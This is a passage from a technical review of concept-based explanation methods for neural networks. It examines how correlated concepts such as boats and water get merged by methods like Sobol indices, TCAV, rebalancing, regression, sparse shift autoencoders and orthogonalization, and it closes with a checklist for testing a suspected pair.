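| **w** + 0.75**b** | 90% | 10% |
| **w** + **b** | 100% | 0% |

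Independent multipliers can also create activations that the network has rarely or never met. Imagine two networks, one whose boat score equals the amount of boat and another whose score is the amount of boat times the amount of water. They agree on 98 of the hundred photographs and differ only on the two boats on land. For a boat at sea, the first network gives Sobol indices of 0 for water and 1 for boat, whereas the second gives 0.57 for each. (Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.)

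This sensitivity is useful for predicting what the network would do with a boat on a trailer, but less useful for explaining its ordinary decisions. Half-strength boats without water had little or no influence on training, so the network's response to them may be arbitrary.

Fel and colleagues compared Sobol and TCAV scores on more than 100,000 ImageNet pictures. They removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell, then repeated the test by adding concepts instead. The Sobol ranking did better both times, including when the concept directions came from PCA and ICA. However, the test somewhat favours Sobol indices because it removes a concept by setting its amount to zero, which is the extreme case of what the Sobol calculation does. It also does not check whether "water" contains part of the boat.

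### Concepts that do little when switched off

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, tested discovered concepts by switching them off. They define a concept's impact as the average absolute change in the output probabilities when its amount is set to zero. Their own method, HI-Concept, extends ConceptSHAP's approach by rewarding a large impact during the search. These are some of the results with ten concepts:

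| Texts and network | Answers recovered by ConceptSHAP | Impact, ConceptSHAP | Impact, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small transformer | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.150 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 95.8% | 0.050 | 0.104 |
| News articles, small transformer | 73.0% | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| News articles, BERT | 93.5% | 0.025 | 0.058 |

On the film reviews, ConceptSHAP's concepts together reproduced about 96% of the answers given by BERT, a widely used language model. Yet switching off one concept changed this figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results to concepts that are correlated with the answer but don't cause it. They compare this to ice cream sales and sunburn, which rise together because hot weather increases both.

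Redundancy could produce the same result. Suppose a network's score is the larger of the amounts of water and boat. In a picture with both, switching off either one leaves the score unchanged, but switching off both reduces it to zero. Shapley values for this score would give each concept a credit of 0.5, and the total Sobol indices would be 0.6 each. A low impact therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use a concept, especially when ten concepts describe a decision between two classes.

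HI-Concept's higher impact is also expected because its search maximizes nearly the same quantity. In a separate test, four people picked the words in 100 news articles that they thought were most responsible for the network's label. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This makes its explanations look more sensible, but the network may have used different words from the ones people picked.

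The most relevant experiment used the artificial shapes again, this time with correlations between shapes that determined the answer and shapes that did not:

| Correlation between paired shapes | Impact, ConceptSHAP | Impact, HI-Concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 0.054 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the difference grows with the correlation. But ConceptSHAP's impact fell and then returned almost to its starting value as the correlation increased. The experiment used one random seed, and the results don't show how much credit went to the irrelevant shapes. The experiment is weak evidence that co-occurrence caused the low impacts on real text.

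### Correcting for confounding with class labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove a different source of false credit. Sometimes a confounder, an outside factor, affects both a picture and the concept labels people give it. For example, greenish light and reflections in a photograph of a pelagic cormorant led an annotator to label the bird's back as definitely green, although this species rarely has a green back.

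Their correction mainly concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. They say that it can also be applied to TCAV. Let *y* be the class of a picture, *u* the confounder and *c* the concept label. The method assumes that

*c = f(y) + h(u) + noise*,

and that *u* and the noise are independent of *y*. Averaging the concept labels within each class then leaves *f(y)* plus a constant, so the confounder no longer varies between classes. In practice, the method replaces each picture's concept label with the average for its class and trains the network to predict these averages. Economists use a similar two-step procedure, called instrumental variables, to estimate causes from data they cannot control.

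For the cormorant, the corrected network predicted 0.11 for a green back, close to the species average of 0.12, where the annotator had given 1.0. On photographs of 200 bird species, the correction also raised how often the right species was among the top five answers, from 39.5% to 49.3%. On artificial data in which the confounder and the class had separate effects, the method's estimates approached the true concepts with more data.

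The correction would not help with boats and water, because water is strongly related to the class "boat". In the hundred photographs, 40 of the 42 boat pictures contain water, so every boat picture would get a water label of 0.95, including the two boats on land. Every other picture would get 0.17. This would raise the correlation between the water and boat labels from 0.77 to 1. With only two classes, the correction removes the exceptions needed to tell the concepts apart. More classes would reduce the damage, since the average amount of water would also differ between lakes, deserts and swimming pools.

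### Does the explanation reproduce the network's answers?

Another approach is to require the discovered concepts to preserve the network's predictions. Even a small error in reconstructing the activations can change a prediction. *FACE* took pictures that a network had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. The network then recognized only 40% of the trains. An importance score calculated from those reconstructions would partly describe decisions that the network didn't originally make.

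The method in *FACE* minimizes

*½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(g(A) ‖ g(UWᵀ))*,

where the second term measures how far the reconstruction changes the predicted probabilities, and *λ* sets its weight. With this term, the network kept all its correct answers in the same test. The method also did better when the experimenters removed the most important concepts. On ImageNet pictures and one of the two networks tested, it scored 0.891 for the resulting loss of accuracy, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT (higher is better).

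But both terms depend only on the product *UWᵀ*, so they can't distinguish sets of concepts with the same product. On the 42 boat pictures, the pairs (**w**, **b**) and (**w** + **b**, **b**) both reconstruct every activation exactly and preserve every prediction. The two pairs would still lead to opposite Sobol scores for a network that ignores water. The extra term helps when the reconstruction loses something the network needs, but it doesn't separate co-occurring concepts.

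For pictures of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted hair, while the new method highlighted facial features. *FACE* takes this as evidence that the network relies on the face. The network may do this, since grey hair and older faces often appear together, but the facial pattern could also contain information about hair. Recolouring the hair in the same photographs would be a better test of what the network relies on.

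Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that tests based on removing concepts are unreliable in general. Setting a concept to zero may leave some of it behind or damage other concepts, and the result may be unlike anything the network normally processes. In the running example, subtracting the "water" vector **w** + 0.76**b** from a boat at sea removes most of the boat along with the water. It leaves 0.24**b**, an activation that no photograph produced. The same objection applies to Sobol indices, which are also computed by changing the amounts of concepts.

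Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's amount by its importance, adds the results and compares the total with the network's output for every class. It does not change the activations. Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two older measures by making a perfect explanation increasingly random. The measure introduced with ICE, an earlier NMF method, gave a perfect result even when the importance scores were random, because it never uses them. Under one version of ConceptSHAP's measure, the perfect explanation recovered only 9% of the network's answers, while a fully random one recovered 97.6%.

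The perfect explanation got a perfect result on SURF. When the importance scores were random, the rank correlation with the network's outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13, although the top answer was still right 97.5% of the time. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually convincing explanations do not faithfully reproduce the network's outputs.

Even SURF can miss a misattribution. Suppose a boat score equals the amount of boat in a picture, but an explanation attributes the score to water. SURF would detect this error only to the extent that the test pictures include boats on land and water without boats.

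### When the context may deserve the credit

Sometimes a surprising importance score is right because the network relies on the context. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys were the most important concept for the class "basketball", ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected, so the network plausibly learned to rely on jerseys, but the same co-occurrence could also cause a misleading TCAV score.

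The researchers also placed segments from each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. The network recognized more than 80% of these stitched pictures for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network classified some stitched basketball pictures correctly, so it doesn't need a normal scene with players on a court. But the pictures combined four concepts, so they don't show that jerseys alone are enough. Testing that would require comparing jerseys without a ball, a ball without jerseys, and jerseys from other sports.

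Context that appears often does not always get a high importance score. For police vans, ACE rated the asphalt as unimportant and the word "Police" as important. This makes it less likely that the jersey result reflects frequency alone, so the evidence that the network relies on jerseys is fairly good, though not conclusive.

Fel and colleagues trace the mislabelling of an astronaut as a "shovel" partly to ski pants, but the evidence here is much weaker. It consists of one misclassified photograph, two influential patterns and the researchers' names for those patterns. Their explanation would be more convincing if adding ski pants to people in other pictures, with no snow or dirt in view, also raised the shovel score.

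Darkness would be even harder to assess. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns are dark, so a discovery method might well rank "darkness" as important for that class. Photographing the same lantern in daylight would be an ambiguous test, because daylight also makes the glowing face harder to see. A lower score could mean that the network relied on the dark background or that the glow was less visible. Darkening pictures of ordinary pumpkins would be more informative. If the network then classified them as jack-o'-lanterns, darkness itself would be affecting its answer.

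### The causal concept effect

What these cases lack is a measurement of what happens when only the disputed concept changes. The causal concept effect of water on the boat score is

*E[score | do(water = 1)] − E[score | do(water = 0)]*.

The notation *do(water = 1)* means that an experimenter puts water into the picture and leaves the boat as it was. This differs from comparing pictures that happen to contain water with pictures that do not, since the first group also contains more boats. In the hundred photographs, the two calculations give:

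| What the boat score depends on | Difference between pictures with and without water | Causal effect of water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat alone | 0.76 | 0 |
| Half boat, half water | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Water alone | 1 | 1 |

The simple difference is large in every row, so it is little help in telling whether the network uses water. The causal effect gives the right answer only if the experimenter can change the water without changing anything else. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* (2019), an earlier paper that Bahadori and Heckerman mention, uses a generative network to remove the correlations between concepts. But if the generative network has learned from its own training pictures that water usually comes with boats, it may add a boat whenever it adds water, and the estimated effect would again be too high.

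Removing a concept can also make its effect look too small, because the network may infer the missing concept from its surroundings, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* reported. For example, suppose a middle layer estimates the amount of water as the larger of **w** and 0.9**b**, because boats are nearly always on water, and the final score depends only on this estimate. Removing the water from a picture of a boat at sea lowers the score only from 1 to 0.9, so water wrongly seems almost irrelevant.

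The small change correctly measures the effect of visible water in that picture, but it underestimates the importance of the network's representation of water. An experimenter can test this further by removing the boat and the water separately and together. Removing only the boat leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0, so either one is enough to keep the score high. The experimenter could then change the water estimate directly, at or after the layer that computes it. This would show that the score depends on the estimate, because no later step in this network could restore it from the boat.

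## Separating concepts with labels, paired data and constraints

Many of the errors in the running example arise because only 12 of the 100 photographs show a boat without water or water without a boat. The most direct remedy is to give these rare combinations more weight or create more examples of them. Other remedies restrict the directions a method may return.

### Rebalancing

Rebalancing gives every combination of two concepts the same total weight:

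| Contents | Photographs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 40 | 0.00625 | 0.25 |
| Empty water | 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Boat on land | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 48 | 0.0052 | 0.25 |

The photographs with water now have a total weight of 0.5, as do the photographs with a boat, and the photographs with both have 0.25. The covariance between water and boat is therefore 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

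This removes several of the errors calculated earlier. The difference between the average activations with and without water changes from **w** + 0.76**b** to exactly **w**. ICA's guarantee now applies, because the two amounts are independent. For NMF, a boat direction of **b** + 0.5**w** now adds 5% to the error instead of less than half a percent, so a program is much less likely to return it. PCA doesn't benefit, because water and boat now have equal variances. Making water somewhat more common than boats, while keeping the two independent, would solve that.

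However, rebalancing gives the two photographs of boats on land a quarter of the total weight. Each counts as much as 20 photographs of boats at sea, and the whole collection is equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted photographs (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). Suppose both boats on land are on trailers, which the network represents by a third perpendicular direction **t**. Rebalancing then changes the difference between pictures with and without boats from **b** + 0.78**w** + 0.05**t** to **b** + 0.5**t**, removing the water component but increasing the trailer component tenfold.

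Only more photographs of boats on land, in varied settings, would fix this. If 2% of pictures show a boat on land, finding 50 of them takes about 2,500 randomly chosen pictures, though a targeted search would be quicker. Rebalancing also requires labels for both concepts, so someone has to suspect first that the pair is a problem. It quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, since ten concepts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

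### Regression on all the labels

Labels can also correct for co-occurrence without new weights. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, regress the activations on the labels for all concepts at once:

*B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀA/n*

*A* holds the activations of *n* pictures and *Y* holds their labels, both with their averages subtracted. Each row of *B* estimates how the activations change with one concept when the other labelled concepts stay the same. The small penalty *α* keeps the estimates stable when labels are strongly correlated or rare.

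Without a penalty, the rows for the hundred photographs are exactly **w** and **b**. With *α* = 0.01, the value Zhou and Gerych used, the water row points along **w** + 0.07**b**, about 4 degrees from **w**. Even without any boats on land, the regression could find **b** by comparing boats at sea with empty lakes, if the contributions of boat and water add up.

The correction covers only the concepts on the list. If nobody had labelled boats, the water direction would again contain 0.76 of **b**. In Zhou and Gerych's experiment, a language model labelled photographs of objects for 256 visual properties. It judged only the main object and ignored the background, so this procedure would not have controlled for the water around a boat.

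### Generated images

An image generator can supply combinations of concepts that the photographs lack. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained a network to change one attribute of a picture and keep the others. They used the new images to train more robust classifiers, but such images could also be used to discover concepts.

Suppose a generator removes the boat from copies of 30 pictures of boats at sea and the water from copies of 38. With these copies added, the collection has 40 boats at sea, 40 empty lakes, 40 boats on land and 48 pictures with neither boats nor water, and the correlation between boats and water falls from 0.77 to about 0.05.

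However, 38 of the 40 boats on land would be edited pictures, and none of the boats at sea would be. Traces of editing, such as a blur where the water used to be, would co-occur with boats on land, and a discovery method could include them in a concept. Editing some pictures of all four kinds, for instance by replacing some of the sea with other sea, would make such traces less informative.

The method needs labels for the attributes it changes. Reddy and colleagues also point out that the images get harder to generate as the attributes become more strongly confounded, which is when the images are most needed.

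*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids concept labels by training a generator with several controls, each of which should change a picture in a way that shifts the classifier's output. A second network compares the pictures before and after the change and predicts which control produced it. Training penalizes the generator when the prediction is wrong, so the controls must have recognizably different effects. But each control can still change several concepts at once. One could add a boat and water, and another a boat and clouds. Training also penalizes unrealistic pictures, which could discourage the generator from showing boats without water if the real photographs rarely do. The method is therefore better suited to suggesting concepts than to separating a pair that co-occurs.

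### Pairs of inputs

Pairs that differ in a single concept make separation much easier. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) trained 4,260 generative models, many on scenes in which two properties were correlated, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. It proves that a model of this kind, which assumes its internal variables are independent, can fit correlated data perfectly only if those variables mix the true properties.

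In a typical model, one variable followed the line along which size and angle increased together, and another measured departures from that line, like PCA's two components for water and boat. On the researchers' measure of entanglement, strongly correlated pairs scored 0.38 and uncorrelated pairs 0.09. Using 100 labelled examples to convert the two mixed variables into size and angle lowered the correlated pairs' score to 0.17, and using 10,000 lowered it only to 0.15.

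Training on pairs of scenes that differed in one property worked better and often separated the properties perfectly. The researchers chose pairs that preserved the correlation. If large objects always appeared at large angles, the two scenes in a pair differed only slightly in size, but this small difference was enough for the training to work.

Real photographs rarely come in such pairs. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, approximate these pairs by matching. For a change such as "clean" to "dirty", they take equal numbers of photographs of clean and dirty kitchens and pair them to minimize the total distance between the activations in each pair. They assume that photographs with similar activations resemble each other in everything except cleanliness.

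Matching can fail when there are too few suitable partners. Suppose we pair each of the 42 boat pictures with a different picture without a boat. The ten empty lakes are the best partners for ten of the boats at sea, but the other 30 must be paired with pictures that show neither a boat nor water. The average difference is then **b** + 0.71**w**, hardly better than the **b** + 0.78**w** obtained without matching. Keeping only the 12 closest pairs, or reusing the lakes, gives exactly **b**, but the result then depends on very few photographs.

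A direction learned from one kind of picture may also fail on another. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 vision models and ten kinds of change. They found a consistent direction in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, such as kitchens, but in only 52.2% of tests that applied a direction from one kind to another. Pictures of boats in boatyards may therefore be poor evidence of how a network represents boats at sea.

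### Training on differences

Sparse shift autoencoders, which kept a steady score under strong correlation in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, use pairs that may differ in several unknown concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, subtract one input's activations from the other's and train the autoencoder on the difference **δ**. They minimize

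*E ‖**δ** − q(r(**δ**))‖²*, subject to *E ‖r(**δ**)‖₁ ≤ β*.

The encoder *r* translates a difference in activations into changes in concepts, and the decoder *q* translates those changes back. The limit *β* keeps the total change small. Concepts that are the same in both inputs cancel out, so the autoencoder only has to represent those that differ.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this approach recovers the directions of the varying concepts, up to order and scale, under four main conditions:

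- The network encodes the varying concepts along linearly independent directions.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must, between them, change every other varying concept.
- When several concepts change in a pair, the amounts of change vary continuously and not always in the same ratio.
- The training limit equals the average number of concepts that change. (The theorem counts changes, whereas practical training adds up their sizes.)

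The second condition allows boat and water to be correlated, but they may not always change together. Pairing the hundred photographs at random gives:

| Difference within a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Only water | 11% |
| Only boat | 10% |
| Boat and water appear or disappear together | 38% |
| One appears and the other disappears | 0.4% |

About 21% of the pairs isolate one concept, but only 12% of the photographs do. If there were no photographs of boats on land, NMF could not determine the boat direction, but pairing a boat at sea with an empty lake would still isolate the boat.

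The hundred photographs still break the third condition, because every boat and every stretch of water counts as fully present or absent. More than a third of the pairs therefore differ by exactly **w** + **b**, which is a single change if the directions are **w** and **w** + **b**. Describing a pair takes 0.70 changes on average with these directions and 0.99 with **w** and **b**, so a method that minimises changes would favour the merged direction. If the boats varied in size and the water filled different shares of the picture, no single direction could cover all the pairs in which both change, and the merged direction would lose this advantage.

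On word pairs with correlated concepts, the best-matching latents had an average correlation of 0.90 with the labels, compared with 0.58 for a published SAE. The method doesn't need concept labels for training, but people have to name the directions afterwards. They also have to choose the pairs and the limit without knowing how many concepts change.

These methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Needed in advance | Main risk |
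|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | labels for the pair and examples of all four combinations | a few photographs dominate |
| Joint regression | labels for every relevant concept | unlisted concepts stay mixed in |
| Generated images | labelled attributes and a reliable generator | editing leaves traces |
| Matched pairs | labels for the concept that changes and a meaningful distance | partners differ in other ways |
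| Sparse shift autoencoders | pairs in which concepts change separately | concepts that change in a fixed ratio merge |

### Forcing directions apart

Orthogonalization leaves the data as they are and pushes the concept directions towards right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* trains the vectors for all labelled concepts together by minimizing

*L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²*.

The first term fits each vector to its labels. The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, so *CCᵀ* contains their cosine similarities. The second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The weight *α* balances the two terms, and another weight, *β*, can increase the penalty on selected pairs, such as beard and necktie.

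The experiments used photographs from CelebA, labelled for 40 facial attributes, and synthetic birds from FunnyBirds. For each type of beak, 70% of the birds had a particular tail, and the remaining 30% had one of the other two. If the four beaks were equally common, the correlation between the first beak and its usual tail was about 0.53. These concepts are easier to separate than boats and water, because every combination is fairly common.

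On both datasets and with two image classifiers, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular within 300 rounds of training. The researchers used AUROC, the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, to measure how well each vector still detected its concept. In most experiments, the average AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. Among the CelebA attributes, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In one test, values of *α* between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but much larger values gave perpendicular vectors that detected the concepts poorly.

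The perpendicular vectors also worked better for steering. Adding the ordinary "necktie" vector to a generator's internal values gave the edited faces neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. Adding the perpendicular vector produced neckties with fewer side effects, although the evidence is a small number of example pictures.

A test of shortcut removal gives stronger evidence. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations helped slightly when every picture had a timestamp, but significantly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. When they removed the perpendicular vector instead, the classifier did well on both.

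### Concept whitening

An earlier paper, *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020), builds perpendicular axes for concepts into the network itself. It replaces one of a classifier's normalization layers with a layer that makes its outputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Training then rotates the axes so that example pictures of each chosen concept score highly on that concept's axis. An already trained classifier needed only one more pass through the training data, and its accuracy at recognizing scenes stayed within one percentage point of the original. The average similarity between the activations of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05.

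At an early layer, though, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Chen and colleagues explain that an early layer can't represent anything as complex as an airplane, so it uses a simpler approximation. Zhou and Gerych attribute this to co-occurrence, because the method aligns the axis with average airplane pictures, which include sky. Both explanations could be true.

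Like PCA, whitening produces uncorrelated axes, so two of them cannot both measure the true amounts of correlated concepts, such as water and boat.

### Right angles and separate meanings

In the running example, orthogonalization can work very well. The ordinary vectors are **w** + 0.76**b** for water and **b** + 0.78**w** for boat, only 15 degrees apart. Turning them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives almost exactly **w** and **b**. This works because the network represents the two concepts at right angles and they are about equally common.

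Two concept vectors can be perpendicular even if each mixes both concepts. Suppose the water vector stays at **w** + 0.76**b** and only the boat vector changes, to **b** − 0.76**w**. The two are then exactly perpendicular, and each detects its concept perfectly on the hundred photographs, with an AUROC of 1. But adding this "boat" vector to the activations would also remove water.

Two concepts can change independently even if their directions aren't perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the common view that only perpendicular features can do this, which is true if the network measures each concept along that concept's own direction. But suppose the water direction **w** and the boat direction **b** are 60 degrees apart, and a later layer measures boats along a direction perpendicular to **w**. Adding water then leaves the boat measurement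 unchanged. Orthogonalizing the vectors in this network would turn each about 15 degrees away from its concept's true direction, and the "water" vector would contain a negative amount of boat.

A more careful version of the linear representation hypothesis allows for this. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that this version expects separable concepts to be perpendicular only under a suitable way of measuring angles, called a causal inner product. For any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, so ordinary right angles have no special status. If there are more concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make all the concepts perpendicular.

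*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues for a different kind of orthogonality. It defines concepts by their effects on the input and requires those effects to be orthogonal, as in independent mechanism analysis. Under this definition, boat and water can be separate concepts no matter how often they occur together. But the definition applies to pixels and doesn't justify forcing concepts to be orthogonal in the network's activations.

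Zhou and Gerych's experiments allow a direct comparison. They trained small networks, called adapters, on top of a fixed image model and in some cases penalized overlap between concept directions. They then added the directions of ten attributes of an object and searched for its picture among 278. In each row, the directions come from joint regression, and overlap is the root mean square of their cosine similarities:

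| Directions pushed apart in training | Overlap | Picture in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| None, then made exactly perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Differences between group averages | 0.109 | 51.8% |
| Joint-regression directions | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Training that pushed the directions apart improved the result from 57.2% to 62.0% when the search used the group-average directions, but it was worse than doing nothing when co-occurrence had distorted the directions. Exactly perpendicular directions did not give the best result. Correcting for co-occurrence first therefore matters more than reaching exactly 90 degrees. Mueller and colleagues, who found that steering often changed several concepts at once, similarly caution that methods designed to make features orthogonal may not recover independent mechanisms.

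### When the merged concept is the faithful one

All these methods assume that the network represents the two concepts separately. Under shared encoding, it represents boat and water along one direction **s**, so the ordinary vector for each would be **s**. An orthogonality penalty can still produce two different vectors by adding a direction **n** in which the activations never vary. The vectors **s** + **n** for water and **s** − **n** for boat are perpendicular when **s** and **n** have equal length. Both rank every picture exactly as **s** does, with an AUROC of 0.996 for each concept on the hundred photographs. The right angle and the high AUROC both suggest that the separation succeeded, although the network can't tell a lake from a boat on a trailer.

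In that case, the separated explanation describes the network less accurately, even though it describes the world more accurately. If the aim is to explain the network's decisions, "boat or water" is the right concept to report.

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating correlated properties, such as foot length and body height. A representation that separates them should remain useful when the correlation changes, let people vary one property without the other, and help prevent decisions from depending on protected attributes such as sex. These are good reasons to train a network to represent the properties separately, but they don't justify describing an existing network as if it already does.

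Separating concepts can still help with steering, because a good steering vector doesn't have to be the network's own concept direction. Suppose the water direction **w** and the boat direction **b** are 60 degrees apart, and the network measures each concept along its own direction. Adding **b** also raises the water measurement, by half as much as the boat measurement. Adding **b** − 0.5**w** raises only the boat measurement, so it is the better vector for adding a boat, even though **b** correctly describes what a boat adds to the activations. If the two directions are identical, no vector added at that layer can raise one measurement without the other, and the steering has to happen at an earlier layer where boat and water are still separate.

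Successfully changing the target concept does not show that steering left everything else alone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tied a concept more and more closely to the rest of the input. After steering, a classifier recognized the new concept in every case, but the error relative to the correct result, in which only the concept changed, rose from 0.011 to 0.206.

Co-occurrence can, in contrast, help with detection. On 174 of the concepts in Zhou and Gerych's experiments, the simple group-average directions had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.868 for the separated ones. Someone who only wants to find pictures of boats may prefer a direction that also responds to water.

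### Checking a suspected pair

For a pair of concepts that may have merged, these methods suggest a practical check:

1. Count the four combinations in the discovery data and the probe data, and in the network's training data if they are available. A zero in a small sample doesn't prove that a combination never occurs. If 2% of all pictures show a boat on land, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.
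2. Run the discovery method again on rebalanced data, and repeat it with different rare examples left out. If the boat direction changes a lot when one photograph of a trailer is missing, there are too few examples. If boat and water now appear as two stable patterns, the original data probably caused the merging.
3. Change one concept at a time in matched pictures, and record the effect on both the activations and the output. If adding a boat and adding water move the activations in the same direction, the merged pattern is probably faithful. The effect on the output shows whether the network relies on either concept.
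4. If the rare combinations are missing and nobody can collect or convincingly create them, report the pair as unresolved. The pattern's name should then be "boat and water, not separated", and its importance score should apply to the two together.
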